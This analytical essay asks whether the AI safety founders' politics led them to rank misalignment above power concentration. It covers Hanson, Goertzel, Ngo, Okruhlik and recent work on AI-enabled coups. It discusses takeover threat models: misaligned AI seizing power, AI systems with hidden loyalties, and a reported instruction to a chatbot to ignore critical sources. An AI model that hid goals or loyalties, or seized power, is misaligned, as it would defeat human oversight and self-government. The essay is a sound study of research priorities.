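The people who worried Yudkowsky most were privately funded developers, and he tried to limit their power along with everyone else's. Bostrom mentioned owners and designers too. This counts against the version of the political explanation in which the founders feared governments but assumed that private developers would use an obedient AI well. That version fits Yudkowsky better in 2001, when, by his own account, he repeated the arguments against government control and still had hopes for private industry. A couple of passages from 2002 and 2004 weaken that version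 of the explanation but don't refute it.

A critic can still see politics in Yudkowsky's answer. He responded to the question of who should rule by proposing what to program. His proposal restrains only developers who choose to adopt it, and he did not discuss courts, elections or inspectors. Calling political argument a distraction also has political consequences, and that attitude is common among people who distrust governments. This is some evidence that his politics influenced which remedies he took seriously.

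The fullest early treatment of tyranny in the founders' circle came from a libertarian, the George Mason University economist Bryan Caplan. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković that also contains a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes ended largely because new leaders lost faith in the system and because people could see that life was better in freer countries. A totalitarian world government, he wrote, would have no freer neighbours, and new technology could solve its problem with succession. He discussed surveillance, longer lives for dictators and genetic screening for obedience, but gave AI little attention. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for another thousand.

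Caplan also warned that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring this one about. The argument can persuade people who aren't libertarians, but one would expect a libertarian to notice it. His chapter confirms that libertarian politics could lead someone to put power concentration first.

So the founders knew of the danger, and one of them published a chapter on it, but they did little about it afterwards. Research on who should govern AI grew only around 2016 to 2018, and sustained work on AI-enabled power grabs came later still. Critics who make the neglect claim therefore have a stronger complaint than ignorance, because the founders knew of the danger and chose to work on other things. But these critics can't use the simplest political explanation, that the founders' politics kept them from seeing the danger.

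### Allies who disagreed

Some of the most prominent people with libertarian and transhumanist politics knew the arguments about misalignment but did not make it their focus. This suggests that those politics alone were not enough to produce that focus.

Robin Hanson, another George Mason economist, had much the same political and transhumanist beliefs as Yudkowsky. He leans libertarian, had taken part in the Extropians' discussions, and in 2008 was writing for the same blog as Yudkowsky, Overcoming Bias. After their long public argument over AI that year, they even agreed that people should arrange to have their bodies frozen in the hope of revival.

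Hanson opened with a thought experiment about an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. Instead of selling them, it plans to keep improving them in private until it can emerge and take over the world. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor to believe this plan. Tools have always helped improve other tools, he argued, but bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and most growth comes from many small innovations that firms trade with one another. He therefore expected advanced AI to arrive across a whole economy, with no single system in a position to seize control.

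Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign its own intelligence would be unlike any previous tool. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that the default result of rapid self-improvement is an unfriendly AI, "built by researchers with shallow insights", whose values would drift as it changed itself and then become fixed. He added that his argument would hold even if the improvement took two years rather than a week.

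Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about economics and computing. Hanson also made political arguments, but he made them against Yudkowsky's position. He complained that describing AI as a contest with one winner encourages people to treat one another as enemies. In a 2009 post he argued that people should care more about whether future robots obey the law than about whether they share our values, since we already live safely among people whose values differ from ours. Libertarians usually trust law, contracts and markets to let strangers live together, and Hanson used this idea to argue that alignment matters less than Yudkowsky thought.

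Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, is an even better test because he represents the politics in question as fully as anyone. In a 1998 discussion of the Singularity, he argued that superintelligent machines would have to work through human institutions, investment and supply chains, which would slow them down. He later proposed a "proactionary principle", under which people should weigh the costs of restricting a technology as carefully as its dangers, and in 2023 he wrote against calls to halt AI development. His first objection was economic and his later ones were largely political, but both led him away from the founders' priority. Critics who trace the fear of misalignment to Extropianism have to explain why More, its founder, did not share it.

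Caplan, a libertarian, shared their politics but not their transhumanism. In reply to a list of claims from Yudkowsky, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", a point Yudkowsky had denied in 1998. But Caplan did not expect disaster, and in 2017 he bet Yudkowsky that AI would not wipe out humanity by 2030.

Transhumanists further to the left also disagreed with the founders. James Hughes, the sociologist who later criticised Gebru and Torres's account, had argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) for a "democratic transhumanism" in which governments would make enhancement safe and available to everyone. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* compared hopes and fears about the Singularity with religious movements that expect the end of the world. In 2010 he warned that transhumanists were too ready to disparage liberal democracy and to put their hopes in technocratic elites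 and machine saviours. For Hughes, a plan for a few programmers to build a benevolent superintelligence on everyone's behalf raises the question of who authorised them to do so.

Hughes's dissent is the best evidence in this group for the political explanation. He knew the founders' arguments and shared their transhumanism but not their alleged libertarianism, and he gave more weight to who holds power, as the explanation predicts. But he was also less inclined than Yudkowsky to believe in a sudden leap to superintelligence, which could explain the same emphasis.

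Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whom Gebru and Torres associate with Cosmism, was not a libertarian either. Around 2000 he criticised the Extropians for combining faith in technology with indifference to the people it would leave behind. But he was an early supporter of Yudkowsky's work, and his praise appears at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*. He later served as the Singularity Institute's director of research. In October 2010 he published a blog post on what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proof of its friendliness would probably end the human race.

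Goertzel said that he could not find a careful written argument for the idea, so he pieced one together and argued against it. He agreed that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but said that nobody builds minds at random. He saw no proof that a machine with roughly human values would drift into something monstrous. He thought a sudden leap in ability was possible, but only after a system had become quite advanced and its makers had had time to study it. He also doubted that anyone could prove that a real AGI would be friendly. He accepted that AGI was risky, but thought people would learn more about its ethics by building and teaching early systems than by theorising first.

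These objections are almost entirely technical. In 2010 Goertzel argued about probabilities, as Hanson had two years before, though a critic who knew only Goertzel's politics might have predicted that he would accuse the institute of ignoring inequality or corporate power. His politics did not obviously change between his praise of the 2001 design and his rejection of the institute's conclusion, so they explain his change of mind no better than Yudkowsky's politics explain Yudkowsky's.

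Among the libertarians, expectations about the speed of change distinguish those who put misalignment first much better than politics does. Yudkowsky, who put it first, expected a single system to leap ahead, while Hanson and More, who did not, expected change to spread gradually through an economy. Politics may influence such forecasts, but here it would have to push people with similar political beliefs in opposite directions.

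The dissent is good evidence that the founders' politics were not enough to produce their ranking, but much weaker evidence that their politics played no part. It comes from a handful of people who wrote a great deal, and the opinions of the hundreds who read the mailing lists without posting are lost. Hanson and More rejected the focus on misalignment without putting power concentration in its place, so neither case shows what a libertarian who expected a sudden leap in AI capabilities and feared tyranny would have prioritized. Selection may also have affected who stayed to build Yudkowsky's institute.

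### Do people now divide by politics?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, has made the strongest case that politics influences how people see AI risk today. In the talk transcript *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), he argued that two forces are reshaping the world: technology keeps increasing what a talented person or a small group can achieve, and bureaucracy keeps growing.

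Ngo said that some people see AI risk as anarchy. They worry that a few terrorists could make a biological weapon or that companies could act beyond anyone's control, and they want central oversight. Ngo associated this view with Democrats and US East Coast elites. Others see AI risk as concentrated power, in which a few officials or companies control the systems everybody depends on. They want to decentralise AI, and Ngo associated them with Republicans, Elon Musk and West Coast elites. He thought both sides had a point and feared that AI safety would split between them.

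As evidence, he showed how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users, how much more a higher IQ adds to earnings now than it did for an older generation, and how many pages of regulation the American government adds each year. These figures might show that the two forces exist, but they don't measure what people think about AI, so they can't show that Democrats who worry about AI worry about anarchy. For that he relied on his impressions of people he talks to, and he later said that officials and other insiders working on AI governance were the most inclined to see the risk as anarchy. He told his audience not to believe the model and asked them to improve on it. His chart of the number of government employees turned out to be wrong, and a reader questioned his chart of government spending.

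Commenters mainly attacked Ngo's account of the Republican side. One accused him of taking Musk at his word, arguing that owners of AI companies gain from centralised control, and cited reports that Musk's company xAI had instructed its chatbot Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk. Ngo replied that the reports did not prove Musk had ordered this, but conceded that he should have distinguished a group's political platform from what its members want. He suggested it would be more accurate to say that people favour decentralisation until they can centralise power themselves, although he thought this a little too cynical about Musk.

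Other commenters objected that the American left already worries about concentrated power. It campaigns against monopolies and criticizes the surveillance company Palantir, and some left-wing critics saw Musk's role in cutting the federal government in 2025 as a private seizure of the state. Ngo agreed about corporate power, but replied that people who work inside government find it hard to oppose the growth of the state. This makes his division less clear-cut, since both parties may fear concentrated power but disagree about whether companies or governments are more likely to become tyrannical.

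Ngo's two political camps also differ from the two priorities in the dispute about the founders. His worry about concentration covers power held by a few AI systems as well as by a few people. In an earlier talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) proposed talking about "misaligned coalitions" instead of distinguishing AIs that act badly on their own from people who use AI badly. These coalitions are groups of people and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge. On his view, much of the technical work is the same either way. For example, detecting whether an AI has secretly changed its goals resembles detecting whether someone has planted a hidden instruction in it. Someone in either political camp could therefore put misalignment first.

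If Ngo is right, his map complicates the political explanation. Critics say the founders neglected concentrated power because of their libertarian politics, but Ngo puts the people most suspicious of bureaucracy, a group that includes libertarians, among those who fear concentrated power. Both could be correct, since Ngo was describing American politics in 2024 and the founders formed their views on a mailing list in the 1990s. But anyone who uses his map as evidence that politics drives priorities has to accept that it links libertarian politics to more worry about concentrated power, not less.

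## When should the origins of a field change what it works on?

Many critics who blame the founders' politics are arguing roughly that a field can spend its effort badly even if none of its beliefs are false. The genetic fallacy objection is weaker against them than against someone who denies that misalignment is a risk. Whether machines could escape human control does not depend on who is asking, but the case for one more person working on that danger depends on what people value, what others are already doing and what else that person could do.

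### Truth and priority

Whether misalignment is a real risk doesn't depend on how many people believe it is, but the claim that the next researcher should work on it can become false as more people accept that claim. The first ten researchers may find the most important problems, while the thousandth may repeat what a colleague has done. A priority that was right in 2000 can therefore be wrong in 2026, even if nobody has refuted any of the arguments for it.

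People who set priorities commonly compare problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability. Politics can influence this comparison without giving anyone a false belief. Suppose two people agree on the probabilities of human extinction and permanent dictatorship. One, a transhumanist who hopes for trillions of future minds, may think extinction is a thousand times worse, while the other, who cares most about self-government, may think the two are about equally bad. They will rank the dangers differently, and no observation of AI systems would settle their dispute.

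Estimates of neglectedness leave similar room for judgment. One person might count every judge, journalist and human rights lawyer who resists tyranny, while another counts only the people who study how AI could bring it about, and both counts can be accurate. A person can also rank every option on a list correctly and still choose badly if the list omits the best one.

The usual distinction between discovery and justification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science* describes it, lets social values freely shape a field's questions and hypotheses. Showing that politics set a field's agenda therefore does not by itself show anything wrong with the field's conclusions.

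### The best of a limited list

The philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, argued that a biased agenda does affect the conclusions, even if scientists judge the evidence perfectly. Her subject was sexism in biology. Her opponents held that a hypothesis may come from anywhere, even from tea leaves, because testing filters out social and political influences. Her argument runs:

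1. Scientists cannot compare a hypothesis with every possible rival. They can compare it only with rivals that somebody has proposed and developed far enough to test.
2. Social influences help to determine which hypotheses people propose.
3. Fair testing picks the best of the hypotheses on offer.
4. If all of those come from the same biased outlook, the best of them will probably share the bias.
5. Fair testing therefore cannot be relied on to remove the bias, and each test that the winner passes makes it look better confirmed.

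In one of her examples, primatologists assumed that a dominant male kept order in a troop. A researcher named Carpenter tested this on rhesus monkeys by removing the dominant males, but he did not remove other members of the group for comparison. Nobody can control for everything, so researchers control for what they think might matter, given their background theory. Similarly, a laboratory could carefully test whether an AI system obeys its operators and never ask what the system would do for an operator who wanted to cancel an election.

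Okruhlik's argument also exposes a gap in Larry Laudan's rule, which reserves social explanations for beliefs that good reasons do not explain. Laudan said that scientists rarely face more than a handful of serious rival theories and can usually, in time, find good reasons for preferring one. Okruhlik replied that this does not explain why they faced those particular theories. The founders might pass Laudan's test because they had good reasons to put misalignment above every other danger they examined closely, but their politics might still have influenced which dangers those were.

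Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing*, accepts much of this but thinks Okruhlik overstates how comparative science is. Scientists say that natural selection is true, not just better than its current rivals, and climate scientists put absolute probabilities on their findings. If testing can show that a theory is probably true, a biased list of rivals matters less.

This objection is stronger for factual claims than for rankings. Evidence might show that misalignment is a real risk without reference to other dangers, but showing that it deserves first place requires comparing it with them. Okruhlik's argument therefore applies to a field's priorities even if Dellsén is right about its theories.

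The list can also be complete but lopsided. Dellsén cites Elisabeth Lloyd's review of 21 evolutionary explanations of the female orgasm. All but one assumed that it is an adaptation, favoured by natural selection for its own sake, rather than a by-product of something else. Lloyd thought the evidence did not support this preference and attributed it partly to male-centred assumptions about sex.

AI safety researchers had a similarly uneven list of scenarios. They compared kinds of misalignment in which a system leaps ahead or gains influence gradually, and in which it hides its goals or openly pursues a badly chosen target. Until recently, they had few detailed scenarios of power concentration to compare with these.

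The list of threat models a field considers can determine which one ranks first, even if nobody judges any of them unfairly. Suppose, for illustration, that a field has nine threat models for misalignment and one for power concentration, that all ten are equally worth working on, and that its estimates of their value contain random errors of similar size. A misalignment model will then rank first nine times out of ten.

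### Adding the missing option

Defenders of the field reply that anyone who thinks it overlooked power concentration can write down the threat model for everyone to assess. After that, they argue, it no longer matters why the field's old list of risks was short.

The reply is right that a new option can lower confidence in the existing ones. Dellsén points out that physicists lost confidence in Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory in the decade after 1905, when they had Einstein's rival theory but almost no new experimental evidence. He explains this with probabilities, which must add up to 1. Suppose a physicist gives one theory 0.6 and another 0.3, and keeps 0.1 for theories nobody has thought of. If a new theory then seems to deserve 0.3, and the physicist still keeps 0.05 for the unknown, the two old theories have only 0.65 to share, down from 0.9.

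The same arithmetic applies to the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks misalignment makes up nearly all the danger should lower that share when there is a good case for another route, even if the case for misalignment is as strong as before, though their estimate of the total danger may rise.

The new option may also have a disreputable origin. Dellsén's example is the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested in the late 1950s that early lung cancer might cause people to smoke, instead of the reverse. Fisher smoked, disliked government regulation and accepted a fee from the tobacco industry. His motives probably explain why he looked for an alternative, but medical researchers could judge the suggestion on its merits, and they rejected it.

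However, somebody has to develop the option before anyone can assess it fairly. Bostrom's 2002 paper described a small group that controls the first superintelligence, so the founders had identified the option. But Okruhlik counts only rivals that people have developed far enough to test, and a few sentences do not meet that standard. By 2014 there was a whole book on misalignment, *Superintelligence*. A fair-minded reader who compared the two would have found the case for misalignment far more convincing, partly because people had spent much more time developing it. But a field can't wait until it has worked out every option. As Dellsén says, scientists have to judge theories long before they have thought of all the serious ones.

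A review of the volume that contains Okruhlik's paper, *Biology and Society* (1998), questions how often such bias lasts. The reviewer thought many of her examples were speculative even in their own time, and so may not be typical of science. The reviewer also noted that theories change as they run into problems, and that we know of Okruhlik's cases only because somebody eventually corrected them.

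The doubt about speculative examples is a weak defense of the AI safety field, because the field's own early subject was extremely speculative. Correction came slowly, with more than twenty years between Bostrom's list and sustained work on how people might use AI to seize power.

### Power concentration since 2025

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They worry, as in the example of the cancelled election, that AI could free a leader from needing people who can refuse, and they single out three dangers:

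- Leaders could deploy AI workforces that are openly loyal to them personally and not to the law.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, which the military or government would then adopt without knowing.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the systems that are best at planning, persuasion or hacking.

Davidson has also shown how closely this threat model matches the older one. In both, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power. In the usual account of an AI takeover, the AI turns out to be misaligned and seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup it seizes power for the small group that controls it.

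Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, *Extreme power concentration*, first published in April 2025, and updated it that December. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers and now lists this problem among the most pressing in the world. Besides a coup, the profile describes two slower routes to extreme power concentration. Companies or countries might become so rich through AI that governments no longer depend on their citizens' work and taxes. People might also become unable to understand what is happening, for example because they rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them.

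The profile makes neglectedness a large part of its case. Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people" working to reduce the risk, fewer of them full time. In September 2025 she knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, although more private money was available. She acknowledged that many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work against concentrated power in general.

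A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, replied that the risk seemed at least as great as that of an AI takeover. The grantmaker wrote that the community had historically focused more on misalignment, and that it was not clear this choice "has held up". The grantmaker hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on the problem by 2027, and invited people to apply for funding to change careers. This doubt is notable because Coefficient Giving funded much of the field's alignment research, but the comment is only a few sentences long and includes no estimate of either risk.

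Others had raised the possibility earlier and more cautiously. The post *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* called it plausible that people working on AI risk were "somewhat too focused" on misalignment. In May 2026 William MacAskill guessed that, adjusting for quality, effective altruists and the AI safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into AI-enabled power concentration. When he surveyed people at a summit on existential security that February, they ranked power concentration as the best problem for one very capable person to work on, with misaligned, power-seeking AI second. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they might not be representative.

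### The reasons people gave for the change

None of these arguments relies on the founders' politics, so a reader who had never heard of the Extropians could assess them all. Hadshar argues from scale, neglectedness and solvability, MacAskill from the ratio of effort, and the grantmaker from the size of the risk.

MacAskill was commenting on a post by Michelle Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, which looks for the causes of the shift. She found three changes in the world that might justify it:

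- Alignment looks more promising than some people expected, because current systems understand human wishes fairly well.
- AI has improved quickly but without a sudden leap, which gives ambitious people time to notice what control of it would be worth and gives governments little time to respond.
- The American government has become less willing to regulate AI for safety and less respectful of the separation of powers.

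The improvement in alignment is the most relevant to the founders because it weakens the technical reason Yudkowsky gave in 2004 for worrying less about who builds an AI. Someone who agrees with his original ranking could therefore support some reallocation today without conceding that politics had distorted that ranking.

Hutchinson then asked what might have caused the shift without justifying it. The 2023 upheaval on OpenAI's board made AI executives' ambitions vivid. American politics had become more divided, which made protecting democracy feel more urgent. And many potential allies find tyranny more believable than extinction, so campaigners have an incentive to talk about tyranny. She concluded that she should give power concentration somewhat more weight than before, but still worried that she was partly following fashion.

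This is reasoning from origins, and Hutchinson uses it correctly. Because her colleagues have political reasons to worry about power concentration, she infers that their growing agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and revises her view by less than she otherwise would. She does not infer from their politics that power concentration is unimportant.

The founders' politics may still have contributed to the delay. People who share an outlook seldom name it as the reason they neglected something, so its absence from their arguments proves little. But the case for changing what the field works on does not depend on whether their politics contributed.

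### What an origin story is good for

Knowing how a field began can help someone decide how far to defer to its consensus, but it affects only the part of their confidence that rests on trust in the field. The same caution applies to the newer consensus, because 16 people at one summit, many of whom probably read the same websites, don't provide 16 independent opinions either.

Knowing a field's origins can also suggest where to look for overlooked risks. Someone who suspects that the founders trusted private developers would look for dangers from company executives, and would soon think of AI systems with hidden loyalties. But the suspicion is only a guide to where to look, and it can point in several directions. Libertarians should have been quick to notice the risk of tyranny by governments, for example, and Bryan Caplan was. Davidson and his colleagues needed no theory about the founders.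 They only had to replace the misaligned system in the familiar AI takeover story with a small group of people.

A field's history matters less for estimating neglectedness than critics tend to assume, because anyone can count the people working on a problem. The history may help predict whether the neglect will last. If people avoid a problem because of their politics, they will probably keep avoiding it, but if they avoid it because nobody has explained it well, a good paper and some grants may fill the gap in a few years.

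A count also depends on whom it includes. A few dozen people study how AI could produce extreme concentrations of power, but far more people defend elections, enforce competition law or investigate corruption. Their work will help with some of the routes Hadshar describes, such as a company that grows rich enough to buy political influence. They are less likely to find a hidden loyalty in a military AI system.

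Finally, an origin story can inform decisions about whom to fund or consult, and this is the use that Okruhlik's argument supports most. She thought that retraining individuals could not remove a bias shared by the whole community, and that the community had to include people with different starting points, who would propose different hypotheses. She argued that it was no accident that certain hypotheses appeared when women gained political power and entered the universities. She did not claim that women think differently from men, or that men could never have proposed the same hypotheses.

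This use has limits too. Rolin discusses the "bias paradox" in *Philosophy of Science*. It arises for anyone who condemns some biases as harmful to knowledge while welcoming others as helpful. A funder who hires a socialist to balance the libertarians needs some reason, beyond the difference in outlook, to think the socialist will uncover something. Okruhlik herself expected progress only from people who were willing to question bias and knew their own science thoroughly.

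Her argument also raises a question about the new work, most of which comes from people with long-standing connections to effective altruism. Much of it retains the older field's assumptions. The profile by 80,000 Hours considers an intelligence explosion, a company that outgrows the rest of the world's economy, and a race to claim resources in space. AlgorithmWatch's concern that the erosion of rights gradually weakens democracy doesn't depend on any of these. If funders support only people who already know one another, the field could produce many analyses of AI-enabled coups and few of other threats. Paying lawyers, labour organisers or people who have lived under dictatorships to write their own threat models would be a sensible precaution, provided the field assesses their work as strictly as its own.

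### The case against moving people

MacAskill's ratio makes shifting effort from misalignment to power concentration look attractive. If every doubling of effort on a problem achieves about as much as the previous doubling, an extra person in a field a tenth the size achieves ten times as much, other things being equal. The next person would then do more good on misalignment only if it were 10 to 100 times as important and solvable as power concentration.

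But the two problems overlap, as Ngo argued, so the ratio overstates the gap. Some work listed under misalignment already reduces both dangers. An audit for hidden goals can catch a system that is loyal to an executive as well as one that is loyal to nobody, and better security at AI companies makes it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with training. The overlap is only partial, because auditing doesn't settle who should command a military AI system or what a contract between an AI company and a government should allow.

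Measures against one danger can also worsen the other. Spreading access to the most capable AI systems would stop a single group from monopolising them, but it could also give more people the means to build weapons and more developers a reason to cut corners on safety. Putting all development under one authority would ease the pressure to cut corners but create the monopoly that critics fear. Hadshar gives the example of government oversight, which makes a takeover by a company harder but a takeover by officials easier. Progress on alignment could also make it easier to seize power, because people who want power may hesitate to use AI that could turn on them, and reliable obedience would remove that deterrent.

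Work on power concentration can backfire in other ways. A detailed account of how to stage a coup with AI may teach the people it is meant to stop. If everyone believes that rivals are trying to seize control, some may try to do so first. Although 80,000 Hours ranks the problem very highly, it advises most people, partly for these reasons, to keep it in mind but not work on it directly for now. The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving also expected the first fifty people to struggle, which suggests that the earliest recruits may achieve less than the simple assumption about doublings implies.

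Some people also think the stakes are higher for extinction than for dictatorship. Hutchinson has long doubted that anyone can predictably influence the distant future, because the effects of most actions fade. Extinction is permanent, but a dictatorship might end. MacAskill answered that humanity would probably survive most AI takeovers, so AI safety is mainly about who guides the future, not whether there is one. If he is right, a takeover by machines is more like a takeover by people than it would be if it usually meant extinction. Hadshar adds that AI could make a dictatorship unusually durable, since a government run by AI systems could keep a ruler's values after the ruler's death.

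These objections count against a large and hasty transfer more than against a small one. If MacAskill's guess is roughly right, doubling the effort on power concentration would take between 1% and 10% of the effort now going into AI safety. Someone can favour that and still believe misalignment is the greater danger.

### A procedure for readers

A reader who meets an origin-based criticism of a research priority can work through it in this order:

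1. Find out what the critic wants to conclude. If it is that the risk is not real, ask for an argument about the risk. If it is that the field ranked the risk too high or neglected another, continue.
2. Separate what you believe because you have assessed the arguments from what you believe because the field agrees. Let a plausible origin story reduce the second kind of confidence, and check the first for missing counterarguments.
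3. Name the option that the alleged bias would have kept off the list. If the critic cannot name one, the criticism gives you nothing to reallocate to.
4. Check whether anyone has developed that option into a threat model, or has only mentioned it. If it is only a sketch, a small grant to develop it makes more sense than a verdict on it.
5. Count the people and money on each side, once with a narrow definition of the problem and once with a broad one, and note which work helps with both.
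6. Ask what the proposed measures would do to the other risk.
7. Put the same questions about origins to the critic's preferred priority.
8. Decide where the next person or the next grant should go, which may not require you to settle which risk is greater.
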